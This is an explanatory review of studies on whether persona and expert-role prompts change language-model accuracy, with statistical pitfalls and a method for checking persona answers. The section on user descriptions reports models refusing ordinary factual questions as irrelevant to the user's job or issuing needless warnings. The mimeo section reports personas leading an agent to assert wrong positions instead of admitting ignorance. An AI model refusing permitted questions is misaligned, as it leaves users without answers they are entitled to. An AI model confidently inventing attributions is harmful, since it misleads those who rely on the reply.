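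Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy averaged 67.8 per cent and differed by only about 1 point between two settings. Its question instability was 58 per cent, which means that, for the average persona, 58 per cent of the questions the model ever got right were wrong in at least one of the 48 settings. So at most 42 per cent of all the questions were right every time, although the model scored about 68 per cent in any one setting.

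The 58 per cent figure depends heavily on the number of settings. One failure permanently removes a question from the group that is always right, and one success permanently puts it in the group that is right at least once, so adding settings can only raise the measure or leave it unchanged. When Guerra-Solano and Li recalculated it for smaller selections of their settings, it was 44 per cent with 12 settings and 54 per cent with 27, compared with 58 per cent with all 48. Accuracy instability, which is an average, fell from 1.3 points to 1.0.

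Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly in each setting, independently of its answers in other settings. Its question instability would be about 46 per cent after 12 settings and 91 per cent after 48, even though it is equally reliable throughout.

Lucky guesses raise the figure too. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options will almost certainly be right at least once in 48 attempts, so the question counts as one it sometimes gets right. A single unreadable reply, counted as wrong, puts a question the model would otherwise always get right in the same group. Only 1.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies were unreadable, and Guerra-Solano and Li reasonably conclude that this can't explain the differences in accuracy. But if those replies were scattered at random, about 47 per cent of questions would have at least one. They are probably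 concentrated on fewer questions, though some of the 58 per cent may still reflect formatting.

Comparisons between models are safer, since every model was tested under the same 48 settings. Question instability was nearly 100 per cent for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 53 per cent for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. How the question was asked in the prompt mattered more than the temperature or the wording of the persona. Occupational personas were no steadier than the others, even on questions from their own field.

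The personas' ranking also varied. When Guerra-Solano and Li compared one of the most stable settings with one of the least stable, the best and worst personas were different. A finding that the historian is the best persona for a particular test may therefore apply only to the exact prompt that produced it.

### 162 roles and no winner

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is one of the largest searches for a persona that improves accuracy. The paper changed considerably between the 2023 original and the 2024 revision. Kim and colleagues cite the original, which had a different title, as evidence that a suitable role improves performance, but according to the revised title, personas do not.

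The revised study tested 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships, such as "mother" or "best friend". It used 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, in 26 subjects, and nine open models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and the same two sentences beginning with "Imagine". The control was the question with no role.

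None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy across the models compared with using no role. Most roles had no significant effect on a given model's accuracy, and some lowered it. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller Llama 3 model, while no role significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, scored only about 0.4 points higher than roles that didn't. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it which role to play. Zheng and colleagues also looked at how common the role's name is, how similar the prompt is to the question and how predictable the prompt is to the model, but none of these explained much of the difference between roles.

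This is good evidence that no role helps substantially with every kind of question. It is weaker evidence against small gains, because the regression accounted for differences between models but not between individual questions, and so lost much of the sensitivity that comes from comparing answers to the same question. The models are also old, and later studies have tested newer ones.

### Choosing the best role for each question

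Zheng and colleagues then gave each question its own role, using the answer key to choose one that had answered it correctly. This raised accuracy significantly for all four models they tried it on. The result seems to suggest that most questions have a right persona and that the only difficulty is finding it.

Researchers tried four ways to find the best role for each question without using the answer key. The first chose the role whose description was most similar to the question, and the second used the role that had done best on a separate set of training questions. The third used a trained classifier to identify the question's subject, which it did correctly 78 per cent of the time, and then chose the best role for that subject. The fourth used a classifier trained to predict directly which roles would succeed.

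No method came near the result with the key. Most did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a persona's effect may be largely random.

Luck alone can produce a large gain from best-per-question selection. If a single attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

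1 − (1 − p)^k

A blind guess at a question with four options has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Ten independent guesses will all be wrong about 6 per cent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). Ten personas that guessed blindly would therefore score about 94 per cent if an evaluator could choose the best answer to each question afterwards. With 162 independent attempts, an answer that the model gives only 2 per cent of the time would appear at least once in 96 per cent of cases.

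Answers from different personas on the same model aren't independent, because the personas share the same weights and often produce the same mistake. This makes the gain from luck smaller than the formula suggests, but a few attempts are still enough to produce one. In the invented table, choosing the better of two answers to each question gives 636 + 64 + 70 = 770 correct, which is seven points above the default score, although the persona itself added only 0.6 points.

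Kim and colleagues chose between a model's default and persona answers in two ways, using either the answer key or the model's own judgement. On the algebra problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 74.4 per cent with the key and 64.2 per cent when the model judged, about the same as with the persona prompt alone. GPT-4 judged better, reaching 77.6 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent with the key.

Researchers who give models many attempts at each problem face the same difficulty. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, studied a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model got every one right at least once. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, excludes purely multiple-choice tests from such comparisons because random guessing inflates the scores so much.

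Dragoi and colleagues recommend counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in a minimum share of attempts. In their example, model A has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50 per cent on a single attempt. If the minimum is 10 per cent, A scores 100 per cent, but if it is 80 per cent, A scores zero. B scores 50 per cent in both cases. The same rule works for personas. If the default gets a question wrong, a cardiologist persona deserves credit for answering it correctly on eight runs out of ten, but not on only one.

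An evaluator who picks the best of 162 persona answers for each question should compare the result with the best of 162 answers given without a persona. If the default answer never varies, the comparison can use answers to 162 neutral paraphrases of the question instead. Only the difference between the two results could be due to the personas.

A model can sometimes choose a good approach for each question. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) showed this with six reasoning methods instead of personas. Using the answer key to choose a method for each question gave an advantage of 17.1 points. A selector trained on other questions captured only part of that advantage, but it consistently beat the best single method. Because the selector had not seen the answers to the test questions, its gain is evidence of a real pattern. The role classifiers in Zheng and colleagues' study could have achieved a similar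 gain but achieved little.

Later work on personas is more encouraging but doesn't overturn that result. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that choosing a personality for each question beat using the best single personality. However, they created the personalities by adjusting neurons inside the model, not by writing a prompt. All ten personalities also lowered accuracy on one set of reasoning problems, so a method could beat the best personality there and still do worse than the unaltered model. Hu and colleagues train a small gate to decide when an expert persona should be active. The gate learns from cases where the model, judging its own answers, preferred the persona's answer regardless of which answer came first. This guards against position bias, but the gate still learns which answers the model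 prefers rather than which are correct.

### The best of 1,500 personas

Choosing one persona for a whole test leaves less room for luck than choosing one for each question, but with enough candidates the best persona's score is still misleading. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a leading commercial model play 1,500 personas from a public role-play collection. In each role, the model answered yes-or-no questions that Netflix uses to check the quality and sensitivity of automated responses. Human annotators had supplied the answer key, so "correct" here means matching their judgement, not necessarily a fact about the world.

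The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. On a sensitivity task, the worst persona scored 0.416 and the best 0.792. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent error comes from using the wrong style of reasoning, and that sending each question to a suitable persona could correct it.

The persona scores still need to be compared with the same model's score without a persona. The study includes two sensitivity tasks and doesn't specify which one the 1,500 personas attempted. Without a persona, the model scored 0.901 on one and 0.622 on the other, so the best persona scored either well below the default or well above it. On another task, rating whether a suggested title answered the user's request, the persona scores ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65 and were most often near 0.45. The default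 score was 0.513, so the typical persona seems to have made the model worse.

Luck must account for some of the gap between best and worst. Suppose each of 1,500 equally good personas has a 60 per cent chance of getting any of 200 questions right, independently of the others. The best would score about 72 per cent and the worst about 48. Real personas are less independent, which narrows the range, and fewer questions would widen it. The range Dong and colleagues found is wide enough that it probably includes real differences, particularly at the bottom, where a role may call for judgements that the annotators would reject. But luck is most likely to have inflated the top score, and they report no test of the winning persona on new questions.

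The best of many prompts can score well by luck. When there are no fresh questions to retest it on, Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare it with the best of equally many random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, one guesser should average 50 per cent, but the best of ten should average 57.5 per cent. They ran 288 experiments with small models, keeping the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat a single random guesser in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of the random guessers.

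Their baseline tests only whether a prompt beats guessing, which is a weak test of a persona. To find out whether the best persona also beats the default, an evaluator can randomly split the questions in half, choose the best persona on one half, and use McNemar's test to compare it with the default on the other. In the example with 1,500 equally good personas, each half would have 100 questions, and the chosen persona would score about 76 per cent on the first half and about 60 per cent on the second.

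## What controlled comparisons have found

The largest accuracy gains from personas come mostly from tests where the role also included instructions on how to work, or where software may have misread the answers. In tests with better controls, an expert role usually changes average accuracy by a few points at most, and sometimes lowers it.

### A maths teacher and a coin

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, made the strongest early case for personas. They tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on twelve sets of reasoning problems. For the arithmetic problems, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They collected several of the model's in-character replies to this message, picked the most immersive one, and put both the message and the reply before every question.

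Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets, and on the other two the model already scored over 97 per cent. It rose from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent on the algebra problems in AQuA, and from 23.8 to 84.2 per cent on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the role acted as an indirect request to reason step by step. The model already reasoned that way by default on nine of the sets. The gains were largest on the other three, where it otherwise answered immediately. The table compares the role with a direct request, "Let's think step by step".

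| Problems | Default | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Coin flips | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| Average of the other nine sets | 77.5% | 76.5% | 80.7% |

On coin flips and swapped objects, the plain request did better than the role, so those gains were possible without a persona. The role did better on last letters and, by about four points, on the other nine sets. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role can sometimes prompt better reasoning than the plain request.

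But their roles also described the task. For swapped objects, the model was a recorder who would "fully record the whole process" and tell the players what they ended up with, and recording every swap already means working step by step. For last letters, it was a teacher showing students how to form the new word. The main comparison has no prompt that gives the same description without an identity, so an evaluator can't credit the role itself. Kim and colleagues later questioned whether a persona matched to a set of problems improves reasoning consistently.

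### A gain of 44 points

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points from expert roles.

Gemma 3 12B made the largest gain, on AQuA. It scored 20.9 per cent by default, 23.2 per cent when asked to think step by step, and 67.3 per cent with an expert role. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing would score 20 per cent. But the model solved 86 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by default, so it seems unlikely that it can only guess at algebra.

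It is more likely that the scoring software misread some answers. It searched for the first text that fitted the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and counted an answer as wrong if it found none. A default answer that discusses option A before settling on D could therefore count as A. If the role led the model to state its choice more clearly, the score would rise even if the algebra did not improve.

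Other results support the same conclusion. On a set of science questions, asking Gemma to think step by step cut its score from 85.4 to 32.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 80.3 per cent on AQuA by default, 82.7 with a role from the researchers' list and 68.5 with an expert role it had proposed itself. Both roles were meant to suit the task, so expertise is a poor explanation for the 14-point gap between them.

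On GSM8K the effects are much smaller. For the five OpenAI models and the four largest open models, adding a role from the list changed the default score by −1.4 to +3.6 points.

### Expert roles, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began by asking what a persona ought to do to accuracy. An expert in the subject should do no worse than the default. A persona with an irrelevant detail, such as a name, should make no difference. And where personas differ in some relevant way, such as education, the better-qualified ones should score higher. Each of these expectations has its own measure:

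- **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with an expert persona minus default accuracy. It should be zero or more.
- **Robustness** is the same difference for the worst of a group of irrelevant personas. It should be zero.
- **Fidelity** compares the expected ranking of a group of personas with their actual ranking by accuracy. It should be positive.

Fidelity uses a statistic called Kendall's τ, which takes every possible pair of personas:

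τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose we expect a mathematics expert, an algebra expert and an expert in groups and rings to score in that order, from lowest to highest. If the mathematics and algebra experts swap places, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

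The researchers tested nine open models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". For others, a language model generated a broad, focused or niche expert to suit each question, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

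The persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. None of its question-specific experts significantly lowered accuracy on any task, and the focused ones raised it on 37 per cent of tasks. With Gemma 2 27B, niche experts lowered accuracy on 22 per cent of tasks and raised it on 11 per cent.

A test can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real loss. With 800 questions and the 13.4 per cent of discordant pairs used in the earlier example, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more. For the smallest task, which had 200 questions, the threshold is about 7 points. The range of 78 to 100 per cent therefore shows that large losses were uncommon, but it is weaker evidence about small ones.

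Irrelevant persona details had a surprisingly large effect. These details were twelve names, such as Gustavo and Yumi, and six favourite colours. The worst name or colour made a significant difference in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and some losses were close to 30 points.

Part of this is chance, which comes from picking the worst of several personas. If six colours had no effect and their results were independent, the worst would still show a statistically significant loss in about 14 per cent of tasks, unless the test corrected for the selection. For twelve names the figure would be about 26 per cent. The lowest rate in the study, 14 per cent for colours on Qwen2.5 3B, could therefore be chance, but chance can't explain the 59 per cent for colours on Llama 3.1 70B.

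Fidelity, meaning how closely accuracy followed the persona's qualifications, was weak. In most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one all scored about the same. Across all models and tasks combined, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, each step closer to the right field by 0.2, and each step in specialisation by 0.8. Models seem to respond to how well qualified a persona is, but someone comparing a few answers would not notice a change of under a point.

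Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of an answer, and having them revise a default answer in character. These methods lowered the smaller models' scores. They made the two largest models less sensitive to names and colours, and expert personas still did not lower those models' scores.

### A loss on MMLU

Hu and colleagues found that expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent by default, 68.0 per cent with the shortest personas (labels of about five tokens, such as "You are a STEM expert"), and 66.3 per cent with the longest (descriptions of about 150 tokens).

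Unreadable output can't explain this drop, because the model didn't write any answers. The software compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and recorded the most probable letter as the answer, so every question had a readable answer.

This method can distort a comparison in another way. After a persona instruction, a chat model may be likely to start with a phrase like "As a scientist" instead of a letter. The four letters then share the small remaining probability, and a slight difference between them can determine the answer.

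One result strongly suggests a problem of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3 per cent on social science questions by default and 21.8 per cent with a persona, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist persona, so they used a general persona of a helpful assistant. The same persona lowered Llama's score on miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2 to 68.0 per cent. A description of a helpful assistant seems unlikely to remove nearly all of a model's knowledge of social science, but a model that kept choosing the same letter would score about 25 per cent regardless of its knowledge.

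Substituting a helpful assistant persona for some of the experts also complicates the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that best fits the headline figures. In the paper's main table, Qwen scored the same with the matching expert as it did by default, 68.3 per cent on science and 63.6 per cent on humanities. Its entire loss came from social sciences and miscellaneous subjects, where Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant instead. Elsewhere they report losses in all four subject areas, which is hard to reconcile with that table.

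### Does following instructions crowd out facts?

The results also allow a rough test of Hu and colleagues' possible explanation that following a persona instruction interferes with recalling facts.

If the explanation is right, longer personas should reduce accuracy more, and they did. But there was no control text of equal length, so the extra loss could come from having more text of any kind before the question.

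Hu and colleagues also expected models with more training in following system prompts to lose more points with expert personas. The losses across the full benchmark followed the expected order, with Llama losing 22.1 points, Qwen 2.7 and Mistral 1.4. However, Llama's figure includes the suspicious social science score.

The third prediction is that if instructions interfere with recall, removing a model's default system message should raise its scores. Hu and colleagues tried this on four models, and all four scored lower, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Perhaps these small models do best with the prompt format most common in their training, so either adding a persona or deleting the usual message lowers their scores. This explanation would fit the results at least as well as interference would, though nobody has tested it directly.

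The same study found that expert personas raised the scores given by a judge model in five of eight categories, including writing. The evidence for better writing is weak, since each category has only ten questions. With a professional-writer persona, Qwen's writing score rose from 7.20 to 7.30 out of 10, with a margin of about half a point either way, while Mistral's fell from 8.05 to 7.45 and Llama's from 7.35 to 7.20. Qwen scored 8.10 with no persona and its default system message deleted. Some other gains were larger, such as Llama's rise from 5.55 to 7.20 on extracting information from a text.

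The results also depended heavily on the judge. When Mistral rated its own answers one at a time, it preferred the mathematics persona's answer in 68 of 100 cases. A larger outside judge lowered the average mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10 with the same persona. Hu and colleagues found that Mistral had rewarded long, step-by-step presentation even when the mathematics was wrong.

Two of the models in the study were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With these models, every persona raised the judged scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's supposed field. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured text before the question triggers more reasoning in such models. Kong and colleagues suggested something similar about ChatGPT. If this explanation is right, the expert's identity contributes little to the higher scores.

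### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain why one found expert personas mostly harmless and the other found that they consistently reduced accuracy.

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | One sentence naming the subject of the task or question | From 5 to about 150 tokens on a broad field, with a helpful assistant where no expert fitted |
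| How the model answered | It wrote an answer, which software then read | Software took the most probable letter |
| Main result | Share of tasks with a significant change | Average accuracy |
| Size of models | 2 to 72 billion parameters | Mostly 7 to 8 billion |

The most important difference is probably how the models answered. A model that writes out its answer can introduce itself as a scientist and then choose the right option, but it can't do this when its answer is read immediately from the letter probabilities. How results are reported also matters. A loss of two points might not be significant on any single task of 800 questions, but it would be clear in an average over 14,042 questions.

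To settle the question, someone would have to give the same models the same personas and questions, and score both the written answers and the letter probabilities. Until then, the large losses on MMLU are better evidence about scoring by letter probabilities than about what people will see when they ask a chatbot to act as an expert.

### A profession in 2,500 words

Kassis ran the best-controlled test on a recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in September 2026. The personas came from a public collection of 503 profession profiles written to make an agent reason like a specialist. A typical profile has about 2,500 words on the field's methods, software, common mistakes and reporting standards.

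The model answered each question under each of five system prompts. The default was "You are a helpful assistant." The others were the full profile of a profession matching the question's subject, the opening sentence of that profile (which states only the role), the profile of an unrelated profession, and a general guide to scientific rigour. Kassis chose the questions, matched profiles to subjects and set the main comparisons before the main runs. The nine benchmarks covered science, medicine, climate and laboratory work, and the answers were scored by fixed rules, without a judge model.

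| Prompt | Average accuracy | Cost of a SuperGPQA answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.7% | 0.54 cents |
| One-sentence role | 72.5% | 0.61 cents |
| General guide to rigour | 73.0% | 1.22 cents |
| Unrelated profession | 72.4% | 1.20 cents |
| Matching profession | 72.1% | 1.27 cents |

The averages give equal weight to each benchmark, including SuperGPQA, the largest, which has graduate-level questions from many fields. The full profile scored 0.6 points below the default, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.5 to +0.2, and cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much per answer, depending on the benchmark. An average gain of more than 0.2 points on these nine tests is therefore unlikely. Unreadable answers don't explain the result, because there were almost none on most of the tests and they were about equally common with and without the profile.

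The matching profile scored 0.3 points lower than the unrelated one, which suggests that knowledge of the right field didn't help. Working methods don't seem to have helped much either, because the general guide averaged only 0.3 points above the default, too small a difference to count as a gain in a test of this size.

On SuperGPQA, answers with the profile and with the default prompt differed in correctness on 77 of 1,193 questions, or 6.5 per cent. Kassis also ran a smaller sample of the questions three times and found that two runs with the default prompt differed in correctness on 7.4 per cent. So adding thousands of words about a profession changed the outcome no more often than asking the same question twice. The model answered 43 questions correctly with the profile but not with the default prompt. These are not proof of expertise, because a second default run would probably have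 produced a similar list.

Scores on one medical benchmark fell by 2.2 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. With this many comparisons, a few such results are likely by chance, and no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The dropped connections

On SuperGPQA, the profile at first seemed much better than the default prompt. It produced a correct answer on the first attempt 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.0 per cent for the default prompt.

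The difference came from failed requests to the model. With the default prompt, 335 of the 1,200 requests returned a provider error instead of an answer, while 14 did with the profile. Counting each failure as a wrong answer gives the profile a gain of 17.6 points.

Among the requests that returned an answer, the default was right 648 times out of 865 (74.9 per cent) and the profile 859 times out of 1,186 (72.4 per cent). The default may have received easier questions on average, if requests with harder questions were more likely to fail. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the default scored 71.4 per cent and the profile 72.2 per cent on the same questions.

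On the first attempt, any long prompt worked as well as the expert profile. The two controls, the general guide and the unrelated profession, scored 72.2 and 71.9 per cent, so the profile's expertise doesn't explain its score. The one-sentence role reached 63.7 per cent because its requests failed about half as often as the default's. Kassis doesn't know why longer prompts got through more reliably. This reliability helps someone who can't repeat a failed request, but padding of any kind might provide it.

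### An agent that runs out of room

Kassis also gave the model 60 problems in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with software. This time the model worked as an agent, running programs and reading their output over many turns. Averaged over three runs, it solved 56.7 per cent of the problems by default and 46.7 per cent with a bioinformatician's profile. The interval for the difference runs from −16.7 to −3.3 percentage points.

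Each attempt had a limit of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes. The agent reached a limit in 61 of 180 attempts with the default and in 88 with the profile. An agent sends its system prompt to the model on every turn, so a long profile adds tokens each time. In the first run, the agent took about 20 turns on average in both conditions but used about 88,000 more tokens with the profile, or roughly 4,200 extra tokens a turn, which is nearly the length of a typical profile.

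Among attempts that finished within the limits, the profile solved 84 of 92 and the default 102 of 119. This suggests that most of the ten-point loss came from the limits, so a user with a larger budget might see little difference except in cost. The profile's higher solve rate among finished attempts doesn't show that it improved the agent's reasoning, since the attempts that hit the limits were probably on harder problems. The agents may also have had software left over from earlier attempts, because the cloud machines were not fully reset, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one on written questions.

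Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that created the profiles. The findings go against the company's interest, so bias in its favour is less of a worry, but outside researchers can't check the raw results because only the profiles are public.

### A label, a file and a search

A file about an expert's published work, unlike a role label, can give a model facts it lacks. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) separates the effect of such a file from the effect of playing the expert. The tool searches for a named expert's public writing and talks, checks quotations against the sources, and writes a file that an agent can read.

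The study covered four experts, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, and used Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. The agent received either no added text, a one-line persona, a profile that a model had written from memory, or the mimeo file. In a fifth condition, it received the results of a simple keyword search over the same sources instead of a file.

The agent answered 20 questions about obscure positions that the experts had taken. It got all 20 right with the mimeo file and 15 to 17 right with the keyword search, depending on which of four models graded the answers. Without access to the sources, it never got more than ten right, whatever persona it had. Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files, so the perfect score is unsurprising, and the sample was too small to show that the file was better than the search. The comparison between the search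 and the personas is more useful because it shows that looking up the sources helped a great deal even without a role.

The personas also changed how the agent failed. When it didn't know what an expert had said, the agent with no added text declined to attribute a position. With the one-line persona, it attributed a wrong position on one to three of the 20 questions, and with the profile from memory, it did so on three or four. It never did so with the mimeo file. The numbers are small, but all four graders found the same pattern. A role can apparently push a model to answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, which is worse than no answer for anyone who relies on the reply.

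Making the agent sound like the experts was much easier. On short requests for advice, judge models usually identified which of the four experts the agent was playing, and the profile from memory was at least as recognisable as the mimeo file. Two of the four judges rated the profile from memory as sounding more like the real person, and the other two found no difference. None of the judges had reference answers showing what the person would really have said.

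The tests were too easy to show whether a file can pass on an expert's judgement. The agent found 94 to 97 per cent of the faults Kassis planted in engineering tasks and scored 94 to 100 per cent on new decisions, with or without a persona.

Specific written methods may help more than biographies. Kassis cites a test in which task-specific instruction files raised the task completion rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. In a similar test on real software projects, the average gain was only 1.2 per cent, and 39 of the 49 files produced no improvement.

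Some of the gains that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found may also come from added information. Their niche experts were written for each question, so telling a model that it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" also tells it which piece of mathematics to use. For the smaller models, a larger model supplied that hint. Writing "This question is about the ceiling function" would give the same hint without a role, but their list of prompts includes no such sentence. The fixed experts, which contained much less information about the question, had no significant average effect.

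### When the persona describes the user

What users tell a chatbot about themselves can also change its answer, even though it assigns the model no role. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short description of the user before questions from five factual benchmarks. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee in the relevant science. Others came at random from a large collection, so a shipbroker might be asking about medicine. They instructed all six models they tested to answer objectively.

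The largest effects were on Claude Sonnet 3, the oldest Claude model in the study. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, it scored 40.2 per cent with no description, 47.6 with a fitting one and 18.1 with a random one. On general trivia, a random description lowered its score from 87.6 to 60.0 per cent.

Guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent, so a score of 18 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases, across all the models, in which adding a random description had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the response was that the model did not know, although it had answered the question without the description. In 206, the response was a refusal on the grounds that the question was irrelevant to the user. These categories can overlap, but much of the lost accuracy came from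 refusals rather than false statements.

Some of the refusals made little sense. One model wouldn't tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question had nothing to do with swimming. Another was asked by a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and gave a warning about illegal activity instead of answering. In 35 cases a model took on the user's identity. In one of them, the model was told that the user was an orthodontist, and replied that its own knowledge was limited to dentistry and that it couldn't name a river.

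Random descriptions affected the newer models less. They lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 by at most 2.4 points on four of the benchmarks, but by between 3 and 9 points on PubMedQA.

Descriptions of the user's attitude strongly affected even a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. On short, difficult factual questions, it scored 31.5 per cent with no description, 16.0 per cent when the user was described as a sceptic (for example, someone who demands primary sources before accepting a claim), and 14.5 per cent when the user was described as someone who would believe anything. Neither description made a significant difference on general trivia. The harder questions may have given the model more opportunity to hedge or decline, but the study doesn't break down these errors.

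The gains from fitting descriptions are also hard to interpret, because a model wrote each description after reading the question, so the descriptions can contain hints. One description, written for a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, mentions pioneers in the study of biological rhythms, which was his field.

### Models and tasks still to test

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only recent model in these studies tested on a wide range of factual questions with controls for role, length and general advice. Kassis ran it with a low reasoning setting, and the provider rejected a request for the high one. The other large comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small. None of the comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026.

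All of these studies also used models already trained to act as assistants, not the raw pre-trained models for which the case for expert personas is strongest.

Most of the tasks had short answers that software could check. Designing an experiment or reviewing the literature on a treatment has no single right answer, and the studies of open-ended work, by Xiao and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, had to use judge models to score most qualities. Testing for expert judgement requires harder problems, where the expert's known view differs from the model's default answer and the default is often wrong.

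The personas were mostly simple. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave each persona a single attribute, while people often combine a profession, a temperament and a name. Kassis loaded the whole profile every time, although only a few of its paragraphs could have been relevant to any one question. An agent that looked up only those paragraphs would use far fewer tokens and might make better use of the advice.

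## Judging a persona's answer without an answer key

Most questions people ask an expert persona have no answer key. Someone may want to know whether a currency will fall, whether to have knee surgery, or why a rare bird is declining. A user can check a forecast once the outcome is known. A user can check advice only in part, because people who follow it see the result but not what would have happened otherwise. An open research question may go unanswered for decades.

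### One answer in hand

Measuring a persona's accuracy takes many questions, so a user with one answer can only check that answer. Comparing it with the answer the model gives without the persona shows where to start checking.

1. Ask the same question without the persona, in a new conversation. A model that can see an earlier answer tends to keep to it. In tests on moral questions by Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models that were shown their own earlier answer changed sides much less often than a fresh run would have.
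2. List the claims on which the two answers differ, leaving out tone and anecdotes.
3. Check those claims against sources outside the model, such as a document, a measurement or a person who knows the field. A reference that the model supplies counts only after someone has opened it.
4. For claims that nobody can look up, work out what each answer predicts, and look for an observation that would tell them apart.
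5. Treat any difference that remains as uncertainty, and prefer an action that is cheap to reverse.

Comparing the two answers reveals only the errors they don't share. If a decision depends on a claim that appears in both, that claim needs checking too.

In an invented example, the owner of a British house built in 1935 finds a damp, mouldy patch low on a ground-floor bedroom wall, behind a wardrobe. Without a persona, the model attributes the patch to condensation and suggests moving the wardrobe and airing the room. With "You are a chartered surveyor" in the prompt, it diagnoses rising damp, which is ground water that the brickwork draws up. It adds that houses of that age have no damp-proof course (a waterproof layer near the foot of the wall) and recommends injecting a chemical one.

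| Point of difference | Default | Surveyor persona | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp-proof course | Not mentioned | Missing | Look at the mortar outside, near the ground | A line of slate is visible |
| Cause | Condensation | Rising damp | Move the wardrobe, air the room and wait a month | The mould stays away, but the skirting board is still damp |
| Remedy | Ventilation | Chemical injection | Depends on the cause | Unresolved |

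The slate shows that the persona's reason was wrong, but its diagnosis could still be right, since a damp-proof course can crack or be bridged by soil piled against the wall. The month's trial is more useful because the two answers imply different results. The wall should dry once air reaches it if condensation is the whole cause, but moving a wardrobe should make little difference if the cause is ground water. The actual result fits neither answer completely. Both causes may be present, or there may be a third that was in neither answer, such as a leaking pipe. The owner now has good reason to put off the injection and pay a human surveyor to test the wall.

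### Ten personas, one model

A quicker method is to put the question to ten personas and trust the majority answer. This works well only if the personas make different mistakes, and personas of one model may make the same ones because they share the same weights.

The usual measure of shared mistakes is the error correlation, r. It is 0 if one persona's error says nothing about whether another will also be wrong, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what correlation does to a group of voters. If each of n votes has variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

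v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent votes would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten personas with an error correlation (r) of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent personas. A hundred would count as about 1.66, and adding more can never bring the count above 1/r, or about 1.67.

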